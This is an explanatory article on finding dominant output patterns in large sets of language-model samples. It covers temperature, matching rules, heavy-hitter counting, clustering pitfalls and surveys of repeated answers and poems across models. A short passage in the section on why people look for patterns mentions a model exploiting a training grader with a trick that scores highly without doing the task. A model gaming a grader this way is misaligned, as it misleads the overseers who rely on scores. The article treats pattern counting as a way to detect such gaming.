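# Detecting dominant output patterns in large sets of model samples

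## What is a dominant output pattern?

A dominant output pattern is a property that recurs in a large share of a language model's outputs, such as the same answer, phrase, plot or mistake. A language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked. A model with a given prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs. A sample is a single draw from that distribution, and can be anything from a one-word answer to the full transcript of an agent at work.

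### What changes the distribution

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2.

Raising the temperature changes the wording more reliably than it changes what the analyst cares about. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and it kept returning Zeus in slightly different sentences. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes the general point that if a distribution has already collapsed onto a few answers, temperature only resamples the collapsed distribution.

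The same prompt often produces different outputs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different completions. The completions differed because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on load. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding errors can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical.

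Analysts cannot always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers, a request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature returns an error. Parikh (2026) warns in *The One-Word Census* that providers do not honour the requested temperature uniformly.

The prompt matters at least as much. Parikh asked 105 models to name a painter. The most common answer was Picasso when the prompt demanded a single word and Vincent van Gogh when it left the length open. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the same 31 questions in plain text and in JSON, a format for structured data, and finds less diversity in JSON. When an analyst samples from many prompts, the distribution is a mixture whose weights the analyst chooses. A pattern that fills 30% of the outputs on one prompt and never appears on nine others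 makes up 3% of an evenly weighted set of ten. A pattern's frequency is therefore defined only for a particular set of prompts and settings.

### Items, shares and heavy hitters

A pattern is any property that many outputs can share. An item is the label under which the analyst counts an output, or part of one, after applying a rule for which outputs match. The choice of rule can greatly change the numbers. In the Feynman test, the most common full completion appeared 78 times in 1,000 (7.8%). But every completion gave the same birth date, and 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", while the other 8 gave "New York City". The top item's share is therefore 7.8% if the item is the full text, 99.2% if it is the birthplace, and 100% if it is the birth date.

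An item's share is the fraction of outputs that carry it. If f of n sampled outputs carry an item, its sample share is f/n. Its population share is the total probability the model assigns to all outputs that carry it. An analyst can compute the sample share exactly but can only estimate the population share.

A heavy hitter is an item whose share is at least a chosen threshold φ, such as 1%. The term comes from research on data streams, which are sequences of items that a program reads one at a time and does not store in full, such as packets passing through an internet router. Bhattacharyya, Dey and Woodruff (2016), in *An Optimal Algorithm for l1-Heavy Hitters in Insertion Streams and Related Problems*, use this "at least φ" definition. Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou (2009), in *Finding the Frequent Items in Streams of Data*, require strictly more than φ. The definitions differ only when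 an item's share is exactly φ. Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou give the example stream a, b, a, c, c, a, b, d. At a threshold of 20%, or 1.6 occurrences, a, b and c qualify under both definitions. At 25%, or exactly two occurrences, a still qualifies under both, but b and c qualify only under the first.

The list of heavy hitters is short, however many different outputs a model can produce. If each output carries one item and k items each have a share of at least φ, those items together account for at least kφ of the outputs. Shares cannot add up to more than 1, so k is at most 1/φ. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives the same argument in terms of counts. At φ = 1% there are at most 100 heavy hitters, and at φ = 10% at most 10.

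The bound depends on each output containing only one item. A story can contain a lighthouse, a keeper named Elias and a violet sky, and each could appear in 100% of outputs. If each output contains up to d different items, the shares can add up to d and the limit becomes d/φ. Counting phrases rather than whole answers is therefore likely to produce a much longer list.

The mode is the single most frequent item. It need not be a heavy hitter. If the most common of many thousands of answers has a share of 0.3%, it is still the mode, but a search for heavy hitters at φ = 1% returns nothing. Finding the mode is a separate problem, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat it as one. The tail is the many items that are each rare, however large their combined share.

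Suppose an analyst samples 10,000 responses to one prompt. Under the model's distribution, pattern A has a share of 30%, B has 8% and C has 2%. The remaining 60% is spread across thousands of patterns, each with a share below 0.1%.

| Pattern | Population share | Expected count in 10,000 samples | Heavy hitter at φ = 1%? | Heavy hitter at φ = 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3,000 | yes (and the mode) | yes (and the mode) |
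| B | 8% | 800 | yes | yes |
| C | 2% | 200 | yes | no |
| Each tail pattern | below 0.1% | below 10 | no | no |
| Whole tail together | 60% | 6,000 | not a single item | not a single item |

A is dominant even though a given output is twice as likely to come from the tail as from A. If the tail held 5,000 equally likely patterns, each would appear 1.2 times on average in 10,000 samples, and about 30% of them would not appear at all. The sample is therefore more than enough for learning about A, but far too small for listing everything the model might do.

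### Why people look for them

The most common reason to look for a dominant output pattern is debugging. A developer with 10,000 agent transcripts, 1,100 of which are failures, wants to know whether a few problems explain most of the failures. If one problem accounts for half of them, it is probably the one to fix first.

In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few patterns where many would be acceptable, which makes its text repetitive. This is hard to see in a single conversation. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) generated about 1.1 million poems to study repetition that individual users would not notice, since each poem looks unique on its own. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) takes its title from a recurring story pattern. Repetition most hurts people who use models to make data. Five of the thirteen researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed did this,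 generally by running one open-ended prompt many times, and overly uniform output was a serious problem for them.

Training can also make a pattern dominant. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. If a trick earns a high score without doing the task, training will make the trick common. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a closely related failure, in which a model settles on a small region of high-scoring outputs and loses its variety. No metric that scores one output at a time reveals this, because each output is good on the dimensions the metric covers. When a model exploits a grader, by contrast, the outputs score well without being good. But an exploit would leave the same trace, a pattern whose share grows during training, so someone who counts patterns and reads the growing ones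 might catch it.

Defaults matter because of scale. One person who asks for a tree and gets an oak isn't harmed. But if a million people ask a model for a business name, a baby name or a stock to look into, and one pattern makes up 30% of the responses, about 300,000 of them get the same suggestion, and none of them can tell that others got it too.

Finding rare outputs is a separate task from finding dominant patterns. The researchers in the interviews also cared about outliers, which they described as rare but disproportionately important for reliability and safety. One of them had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in search of unusual behaviour. Counting works poorly for this task because a behaviour with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. Methods for finding heavy hitters save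 effort by ignoring the tail, so a list of dominant patterns with nothing dangerous in it is no evidence that the patterns below the threshold are safe.

Measuring diversity is also different from detecting a dominant pattern, though people often confuse them. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two typical diversity scores. One sorts M outputs into C classes of equivalent outputs and reports C/M. The other averages the similarity of all pairs of outputs. Each gives a single number, which can be the same for very different sets of outputs. For example, if one answer appears 50 times in 100 outputs and 50 others appear once each, there are 51 classes and C/M is 0.51. C/M is also 0.51 if 49 answers appear twice and two appear once, even though no answer then makes up more than 2% of the outputs. Some scores, such as entropy, do differ between these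 two sets, but they would be the same whether the most common answer was a refusal, a joke or a security hole. Diversity scores are therefore useful for noticing that outputs have narrowed, but an analyst has to count items and read them to find out what the outputs have narrowed to.

### Three ways to get the list wrong

Grouping errors come from a matching rule that is too strict or too loose. Suppose pattern A in the example comes in 60 wordings of 0.5% each and the rule counts every wording separately. A then drops off the list at φ = 1%, and B, with 8%, looks like the mode. A rule that is too loose might merge 100 unrelated tail patterns of 0.05% each into one item at 5%, which ranks above C but doesn't correspond to any real pattern. Parikh had a similar problem in a pilot. A measure based on embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, made one model, ernie-4.5,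 look like the clearest outlier in content. The distance turned out to come from verbosity and formatting, and when the prompt forced one-word answers, the model was in the more conformist half.

There may be no objective answer to whether two outputs are similar. Reif and colleagues point out that text has no agreed units of variation. One of their interviewees had stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked whether they counted as similar. The answer depends on how the stories will be used.

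Sampling errors come from drawing too few outputs or unrepresentative ones. The researchers in those interviews often looked at five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt. Ten samples from the running example will include no B 43% of the time and no C 82% of the time. Drawing more samples makes such misses less likely, but it doesn't help if the samples are unrepresentative, for example because they all come from one phrasing of the prompt when users write hundreds. In that case, more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

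Counting errors arise when the program keeps approximate counts to save memory. Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou show that any algorithm that finds the frequent items of a stream exactly must, in the worst case, store information proportional to the stream's length. Practical algorithms therefore allow a tolerance ε: they report every item with a share above φ, may report some between φ − ε and φ, and report none below that. With φ = 1%, ε = 0.1% and 10,000 samples, the list contains everything that appeared more than 100 times and nothing that appeared 90 times or fewer. This tolerance causes no errors in the running example, because no pattern has a share between 0.1% and 2%. A laptop can also count 10,000 labels exactly, so approximate counting is unnecessary there. It becomes useful when the items are all the phrases in billions of words.

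Counting error is the least worrying of the three because the analyst chooses its limit in advance. The analyst can calculate the size of sampling error if the draws are independent and come from the right distribution. Grouping error has no formula, so the analyst must look for it by reading outputs and checking the labels.

### The samples and the model

If pattern A appeared in 3,041 of 10,000 outputs, that is a fact about the samples collected, given the matching rule and an exact count, and establishing it requires no statistics. Concluding that the model produces pattern A about 30% of the time requires assuming that the samples were independent, that the prompt and settings were the ones of interest, and that the provider did not swap the model halfway through.

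The sample share is enough when the question is only about the samples themselves. For example, someone about to publish a dataset of 10,000 generated film reviews needs to know whether those reviews repeat themselves. An auditor who wants to know what next month's users will see needs the population share, and a sample share can be a poor estimate of it. In one of their user studies, Reif and colleagues showed participants 20 outputs, asked questions such as which proper name appeared most often, and marked the answers against those same 20 outputs. This is a fair test of how well people read a display, but 20 outputs give only a rough estimate of the population share. In the running example, A would appear 2 to 10 times, or in 10% to 50% of the outputs, in roughly 97 out of 100 such sets.

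The guarantees of streaming algorithms apply to the samples, not to the model that produced them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues can prove theirs without assuming anything about the order in which items arrive, because the guarantees cover only the items in the stream. If a caching fault served one stored response 10,000 times, their algorithm would correctly report that response as 100% of the stream, even though the model might produce it only 2% of the time.

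## When do two outputs count as the same pattern?

Two outputs show the same pattern when a matching rule assigns them the same item. The strictest rules compare characters, while looser ones compare grammar or meaning and so ignore more differences.

### Matching words

The strictest practical rule counts two outputs as the same if they match exactly after normalisation, which removes differences the analyst has decided to ignore, usually in capitalisation, punctuation and extra spaces. "Paris." and "paris" become one item, while "It's Paris" stays separate. A program can count the identical strings by reading each output once, so a million short answers take seconds on a laptop. Normalisation can also erase real differences, turning "US" into "us" and "-5" into "5".

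Exact matching can undercount badly even when there are only two possible answers. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to judge in its own words whether each of 500 statements was true or false. With one version of the prompt, the model disagreed with 219 statements by a hand-checked count, but only 89 answers contained the exact token "False". Part of the gap probably comes from answers such as "I think the statement is false", which a case-sensitive search misses.

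Long outputs rarely match in full, so analysts compare pieces of them. The opening phrase is the easiest piece to compare, but comparing only openings ignores the rest of the output. When Reif and colleagues asked for one-sentence summaries of three American presidencies, the summaries for Obama and Trump opened with the same phrasing, so a rule based on openings would put them in one group.

Counting every n-gram (run of n consecutive words) also catches repetition in the middle of a text. A 500-word story contains 496 five-word runs, so the tables are much larger. They are also redundant, because a 12-word sentence that recurs in every output adds nine different four-word runs to the list of frequent ones. *Visualizing textual distributions of repeated LLM responses to characterize LLM knowledge* (Brath, Bradley and Jonker, 2023) reduces this redundancy by folding a short fragment into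 a longer one that contains it, unless the short one is about twice as common. The paper's program also ignores common words such as "the" and word order, so "quick brown fox" and "brown quick fox" count as one fragment. Its running time grows with the square of the input size, which makes it impractical for very large collections.

### Matching grammar

Readers can notice some repetition that a search for repeated words misses. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) looks for it by replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective. The paper defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs at least a chosen number of times in a set of texts, and uses sequences four to eight parts of speech long. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived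 class" fit the same template, although the only word they share is "a".

The method uses a tagger to label each word's part of speech, then counts sequences of labels as if they were words. This takes little compute, but the tagger makes mistakes, and Shaib and colleagues tested only English. The method also ignores what the words mean. In a test for text memorised from training data, exact matching flagged 5.3% of passages and matching on parts of speech flagged 6.4%. The extra matches often had synonyms or numbers swapped. In one, a rent of $5.94 per square foot became $13.92. Matching on parts of speech therefore suits studies of style but can miss serious factual errors like this one.

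Sequences in which each position holds either a word or a part of speech keep some of the content. *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models* (Reif, Kahng and Petridis, 2023) uses them to summarise clusters of generated text in a tool called LinguisticLens. The tool measures the similarity of two texts as the number of n-grams they share divided by the length of the longer text. It clusters the texts by similarity, then searches each cluster for frequent sequences of this kind. It summarised one cluster of music requests as "music you can VERB to".

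LinguisticLens summarizes each cluster using a formula that favors sequences that are frequent, long and contain actual words, so "music you can VERB to" can score higher than the more common but vaguer "music PRONOUN can VERB". This makes the summaries readable, but a summary may describe only part of its cluster. In two case studies with 500 generated examples each, the tool found groups such as "what is your favorite..." and "NOUNS that sound like NOUNS". The interface works best on texts shorter than ten tokens.

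### Counting outputs or occurrences

When the items are phrases, an analyst can count them in two ways. Document frequency is the number of outputs that contain a phrase at least once. Total occurrences also include repeats within an output. If a phrase occurs 200 times in 100 stories, it might appear twice in every story or 20 times in each of ten stories. Its share of outputs is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. The largest nodes in Brath and colleagues' diagrams stood for 500 to 2,000 repetitions from 1,000 responses, so those numbers can't be read as shares of outputs.

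Document frequency is usually the better measure of how many users will see a pattern, but it is higher for long outputs because they have more chances to contain any given phrase. On summaries of film reviews, Shaib and colleagues found at least one six-tag template in 95% of model outputs on average, compared with 38% of human texts. Length explains part of that gap. A template appeared in 98.2% of GPT-4o's summaries and 46.4% of the human-written ones, but both had about four templates per 100 words. Most of the models still had more templates per word than the human texts, and Llama-3-70B had about 15 per 100 words.

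Shares sometimes add up to more than 1 because one output can contain several items. Hedderich and colleagues generated 500 stories about a doctor, of which 142 contained the pair "He" and "he" and 362 contained the pair "She" and "she". These counts add up to 504, so at least four stories contained both pairs. The shares are correct, but a pie chart would misrepresent them because the categories overlap.

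### Mining token patterns to compare prompts and models

The pronoun counts come from Spotlight, a method that Hedderich and colleagues built to show what changes when someone edits a prompt or switches models. It compares two sets of outputs and searches for token patterns, which are groups of tokens that occur together in an output, in any order, much more often in one set than in the other. After comparing several search methods, the researchers chose Premise, which uses data compression. Roughly, Premise keeps a pattern if recording it shortens the description of the two sets. This also removes patterns that largely repeat each other.

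Some of the differences it found would be hard to guess in advance. Naming the doctor Smith raised the number of stories containing "He" and "he" from 142 to 498 out of 500. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini, the number of stories about a Dr. Li containing both "breakfast" and "oatmeal" rose from 0 to 305 out of 500. In stories about a Kenyan farmer, the same change of model increased the number containing the name Juma from 16 to 310.

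Token patterns are only indirect evidence of the behaviour of interest. Among the Smith stories, 19 contained both "She" and "she", but only one had a female doctor. Premise can also miss small differences. In a test where the researchers planted the differences, it failed to detect a shift from 50% to 60% male doctors with 100 stories in each set, though it detected larger shifts.

A second test, on phrases of up to ten tokens, shows how much a score can depend on the matching rule. Premise scored 0.37 on F1, a measure that combines the share of reported patterns that were right with the share of planted patterns found. Much of the loss came from near misses, such as a reported pattern that included "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" but left out "I" and "you". When partial matches counted, about 90% of the reported patterns were right and Premise found about 70% of the planted ones.

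Hedderich and colleagues also tested whether the patterns help people notice differences between texts. They recruited 50 crowdworkers and kept the results of 47. Each participant compared two groups of ten short texts and described any general differences. Without the patterns, fewer than 60% noticed a difference in a doctor's gender, and only 25% noticed a difference in the crops a farmer harvested. Showing participants the relevant token pattern significantly raised both rates (p < 0.05 for gender and p < 0.01 for crops).

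People also saw differences that weren't there. The crops were the only systematic difference between the two farming groups, yet 54% of participants who weren't shown the pattern reported other differences, as did 43% of those who were. The study shows that reading a few outputs is unreliable, but it probably overstates how much Spotlight would help in practice. The researchers created the crop difference by replacing words, which is the kind of difference a token pattern can express. Participants who were shown a pattern also saw only the relevant one, whereas a real user would have to pick it out of a list.

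### Matching meaning

Rules based on meaning can group outputs that share few words. The one that needs the least compute uses a clustering program to group outputs whose embeddings are close. The analyst must choose how close the embeddings have to be, and researchers disagree about where to set such thresholds. Reif, Kahng and Petridis found embeddings less useful for spotting repeated phrasing because embeddings mix meaning with grammar. Two sentences built on the same template can have distant embeddings if their topics differ.

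Two-way entailment is a stricter test, in which two answers match if each implies the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this test to define semantic entropy, which measures how spread out a model's answers are over meanings rather than wordings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counted as three strings, the answers have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

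To compare two answers, Kuhn and colleagues add the question before each one, since "Paris" alone implies nothing. A classifier then labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each direction, and the answers match only if both labels are entailment. The rule ignores differences in tone and word order but separates answers that differ in detail. In the Feynman test, "Queens, New York" implies "New York City" but not the reverse, so the two birthplaces don't match. The rule makes less sense for stories, since two tellings of the same plot rarely imply each other.

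The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Ten thousand outputs form about 50 million pairs, and each pair needs two runs of the classifier. Kuhn and colleagues compared each answer with only one member of each existing group, and they found that fewer than 20 answers per question were often enough for their purpose. Comparing with one member per group is very effective when there are few groups, but it saves much less when there is a long tail of rare patterns. If the tail in the running example holds 5,000 equally likely patterns, about 9 million pairs remain. Merging exact duplicates first reduces the work, as does storing earlier verdicts. *Propaganda AI* (2025) stores the entailment verdicts it gets from GPT-4o-mini.

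A language model can also apply a rule written in plain words. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes a prompt for judging whether a second response would give the reader substantially new information. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea, functional equivalence, in *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark of output diversity. They count two outputs as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and measured 79% accuracy on the remaining 100.

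Under this definition, two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. This suits a user who wants a fresh story, but it doesn't help find overused names. In one set of invented biographies that Reif and colleagues collected, most of the characters were called Elara. A rule that groups by plot could split these biographies across many groups, and the name would not show up as a dominant pattern.

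Asking a language model to label each output separately avoids comparing pairs, so 10,000 outputs need only 10,000 calls. But if the model writes its own labels, it may label one output "lighthouse story" and another "tale of a lighthouse keeper", and the analyst still has to decide whether these are the same pattern. A fixed list of labels prevents this, but it can't reveal a pattern nobody thought to include. The labels will also contain errors, which the analyst has to measure separately.

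### Why similarity does not define groups

Counting patterns requires sorting outputs into groups, but most of the looser rules only determine whether two outputs are similar. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) states that matching must also be transitive, so if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X must match Z. Unlike exact matching, similarity above a threshold does not meet this condition.

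Take three kinds of story, each reduced to four key words, and say that two match if they share at least half of them:

- X: lighthouse, keeper, storm, letter
- Y: storm, letter, sailor, island
- Z: sailor, island, parrot, treasure

X and Y share two of four words, so they match, and so do Y and Z, but X and Z share no words. If each kind makes up 0.6% of the outputs, the way the program turns matches into groups determines whether there is a heavy hitter at φ = 1% and how large it is.

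| Grouping method | Groups | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Join everything connected by a chain of matches | X, Y and Z together | 1.8% |
| Compare with each group's first member, X seen first | X with Y; Z alone | 1.2% |
| Compare with each group's first member, Y seen first | X, Y and Z together | 1.8% |
| Count only exact sets of key words | X, Y and Z separate | 0.6% |

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) groups all outputs connected by a chain of two-way entailments. The order of the outputs then has no effect, but a single wrong link can merge two large groups. Kuhn and colleagues compare each output with only one member of each group because equivalence of meaning is transitive, though a classifier's predictions can still be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues compare each new output with a random member of each group,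 so the groups can differ between runs even when the outputs and their order are the same.

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* instead uses spectral clustering, which considers all the pairwise verdicts together and separates groups that are weakly linked. This makes a single mistaken link matter less, but the method needs a verdict for every pair.

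### Split patterns and false heavy hitters

A strict rule can split a very common pattern into so many wordings that none makes the list, as with the 60 wordings of pattern A. Pattern B, with a share of 8%, disappears at φ = 1% if it has just ten equally common wordings, because each has a share of 0.8%. Drawing more samples won't help, because 0.8% is each wording's true share.

Searching at a lower threshold helps find patterns that appear in several wordings. If a pattern has a share of at least φ and comes in at most m wordings, at least one wording must have a share of φ/m or more. With φ = 1% and m = 10, the analyst can list every string with a share of at least 0.1% and group the strings by meaning. If each output carries one string, there are at most 1,000 to group. The list will contain at least one wording of every heavy hitter, but the analyst must still count the rarer wordings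 to get each pattern's full share before applying the 1% threshold.

A loose rule has the opposite effect, and its errors accumulate. Suppose 1,000 outputs are all different, and a classifier wrongly matches 5% of pairs, independently. If each output joins the first group it matches, the first group collects about 5% of all outputs and the next one slightly less. About 30 false groups each end up with more than 1% of the outputs. Zhang and colleagues group only ten outputs per prompt, which limits this effect. Running the same procedure on thousands of outputs would be much riskier.

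### Checking a matching rule

The most direct way to check the rule is to compare its results with human judgments. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found their entailment test 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The classifier in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples. *SePer* (2025) reports that entailment agrees with human judgments of equivalence much better than word matching does, and almost as well as GPT-4.

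These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on which pairs people labelled. In the running example, two random outputs show different patterns about 90% of the time, so a rule that never matches anything would agree with people on about 90% of random pairs. A better report gives two error rates, one for true matches that the rule splits and one for different outputs that it merges. The labelled pairs should include many near misses, because rules fail on those.

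Good agreement on pairs doesn't guarantee good groups, so it helps to compare the groups themselves with human ones. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) made this comparison for entailment judged by a language model, entailment judged by a smaller classifier, and clusters of embeddings. Across six scores, all three methods fell between 0.60 and 0.89, and each beat the other two at least once, which gives little reason to trust any of them by default.

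An analyst can also check whether the most common patterns stay the same after changes that shouldn't matter, by shuffling the outputs, moving the threshold slightly and repeating the count with a second rule. If the top patterns change when only the order changes, the groups are unreliable. Differences between rules need more interpretation, because an overused name should show up when counting words but may not when counting plots.

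Whichever matching rule is used, someone has to read the outputs behind the top-ranked patterns. In the user studies by Reif and colleagues, a graph of merged words helped people judge which of two sets was more diverse, but they answered specific questions about the outputs more accurately from a plain list. Someone also has to read the outputs to decide whether a repetition is a problem. LinguisticLens showed one user a cluster of requests for the best music of the 70s, the 90s and so on, and the user wanted more of them, to cover every decade, even though they looked like unwanted duplicates.

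## Which patterns dominate the outputs of current models?

Current models repeat themselves most when a prompt allows many good answers and asks for only one. When Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". In longer texts, models repeat stock words, openings and images. How unusual these shares are depends on the baseline, and researchers disagree about which baseline is right.

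### One-word answers

The October 2026 version of Parikh's census covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh gave each model 96 prompts eight times each, always in a new conversation with no other instructions. All but one of the prompts named a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The census includes 78,348 valid answers, which suit exact matching because they are single words.

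In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the pooled answers. The Sahara made up 99% of the answers for deserts, quartz 98% for minerals and Everest 96% for mountains. The median share for the top answer was 58%. Honesty made up 23% of the answers for virtues, the most evenly spread category, so every category has a heavy hitter at φ = 20%.

The remaining prompt was "Pick a word", for which any English word would have been a correct answer. The models still answered "serendipity" in 372 of 816 cases, or 46%, which is not far below the median top share for named categories. "Apple" came second with 5%, followed by "ephemeral", "hello" and "lantern", and the models used only 122 different words. Prompts like this reveal defaults that an analyst would be unlikely to look for, but they are weak evidence of how often those defaults appear in ordinary use.

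The pooled shares also don't show how any single model behaves. A pooled share of 46% could mean that every model picked "serendipity" 46% of the time, or that 46% of the models always picked it and the others never did. The truth is probably closer to the second case, because a typical model gave only about two different answers in its eight attempts at a category. The 816 answers therefore carry much less information than 816 independent draws would.

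Parikh tested whether the models were simply giving the most common word, and found that word frequency explained little. The top answer had the highest word frequency of the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet models answered "potato" 4 times out of 828 and "carrot" 92% of the time. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of responses instead of the 63% Parikh observed. Frequency does have some influence, since models tended to give the more common words within a category more often (an average correlation of 0.30).

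People also have favourite answers, but they favour them less strongly than models do. In psychology data published in 2004, people listed members of various categories, 20 of which are also in the census. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first item each person listed. The top answer averaged 69% of answers for models and 36% for people, and models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

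| Answer | Share of model answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak (tree) | 95% | 31% |
| Doctor (occupation) | 32% | 33% |
| Orange (fruit) | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato (vegetable) | 0.2% | 11% |
| United States (country) | 0.2% | 66% |

The last three rows show answers that are common among people but almost missing from the models, a gap that counting model outputs alone can't reveal. The United States is a special case, because the people in the study were American students naming their own country. Tomatoes are botanically fruit, which might justify leaving them out, but there is no similar reason to leave out oranges.

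This comparison has several weaknesses. People listed as many items as they could, while models gave one word. The students are also a narrow group, and a broader population would probably give more varied answers. Finally, pooling eight answers per model with one per person mixes two kinds of variation. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison with one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data. The gap remained, and the top answer received 75% of model votes and 34% of human votes.

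### Differences between models

Parikh also scored each model by how surprising its answers are, given the other models' answers. An answer that makes up a share p of the other models' answers scores −log₂ p bits, with a small correction to keep the score finite when no other model gave that answer. An answer with a share of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a share of one eighth scores 3 bits. A model's score is the average over all its answers.

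Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30, with 32% of its answers given by no other model. Most recent flagships scored near the low, conventional end, including GPT-6 Astra at 1.41 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.35, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. There was a weak trend toward newer models being more conventional than older ones, but it was no longer statistically significant once Parikh compared models of similar size.

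A high score can mean that a model has unusual favourites or that it samples widely. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight attempts, while most other models gave something else. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 at the normal setting but 0.94 at temperature 0, which made it the most conventional model of all. Its first choices were ordinary, and its variety came from sampling. Of 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, 22 also gave more conventional answers with it on.

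Models that avoid the favourite mostly agree on the second choice. Among condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Asking for something unusual also produces a short list of answers. When 44 models named "an unusual fruit", their answers shifted from apple to mostly durian (44%) and rambutan (34%).

### A million poems

A poem has no single answer to count, so repetition has to be found in its parts. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* paired 15 poetic forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, with 248 topics, giving 3,720 combinations. For each combination, 19 models each wrote a prompt for such a poem, and 16 models then answered all 70,680 prompts. Using prompts from many models reduces the risk that one prompt's wording causes the repetition. The 16 models that wrote the poems were all open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not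 apply to today's largest systems.

"Light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems, and in 65% of those by the smallest Ministral 3 model. Other common words were specific to one family or model. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by the Gemma 3 models and in at most 2% of any other model's. The smaller GPT-OSS model used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and "world" reached 63% in the Qwen3 family.

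Openings also differed between families. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS began 7.9% with "in the hush". Six of the most frequent openings across the families started with "beneath the", while Gemma 3 poems opened unusually often with dust motes. The study counted exact three-word openings, so it counted "beneath the weight" and "beneath the boughs" separately.

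The study also measured the overlap between two poems as the number of content words they share divided by the number that appear in either. For poems with the same author, form and topic, the average overlap ranged from 8% for couplets to 16% for haiku. These overlaps exceeded those of randomly drawn poems, but two poems that share only 16% of their combined content words still look quite different, so the repetition is easy to miss.

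The most common 1% of content words in each model's poems accounted for 46% to 62% of word occurrences, counting each word once per poem. For rhyming pairs, the most common 1% accounted for 31% to 50%. In 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation, the figures were 25% for content words and 12% for rhyming pairs.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, compared with 1,442 by humans, and a larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words. If the rth most common word always has a frequency proportional to 1/r, the top 1% accounts for 53% of occurrences in a 10,000-word vocabulary and 60% in a 50,000-word vocabulary, even though the writer's habits are the same. Size alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, but a fairer test would draw the same number of poems from each model and match them to the human ones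 by form and topic.

Yet the models also have a long tail of rare rhymes. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, and Gemma 3 27B produced about 20,000 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. The study therefore calls the models lazy rather than incapable. Some of the tail is spurious. For example, "eting" counted as a word found only in GPT-OSS poems because the model had written "fle-eting". To learn what a model can do, an analyst should therefore read samples with rare rhymes as well as common ones.

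### Do different models have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that models converge on ideas as well as words. They collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They measured similarity as the cosine between two responses' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

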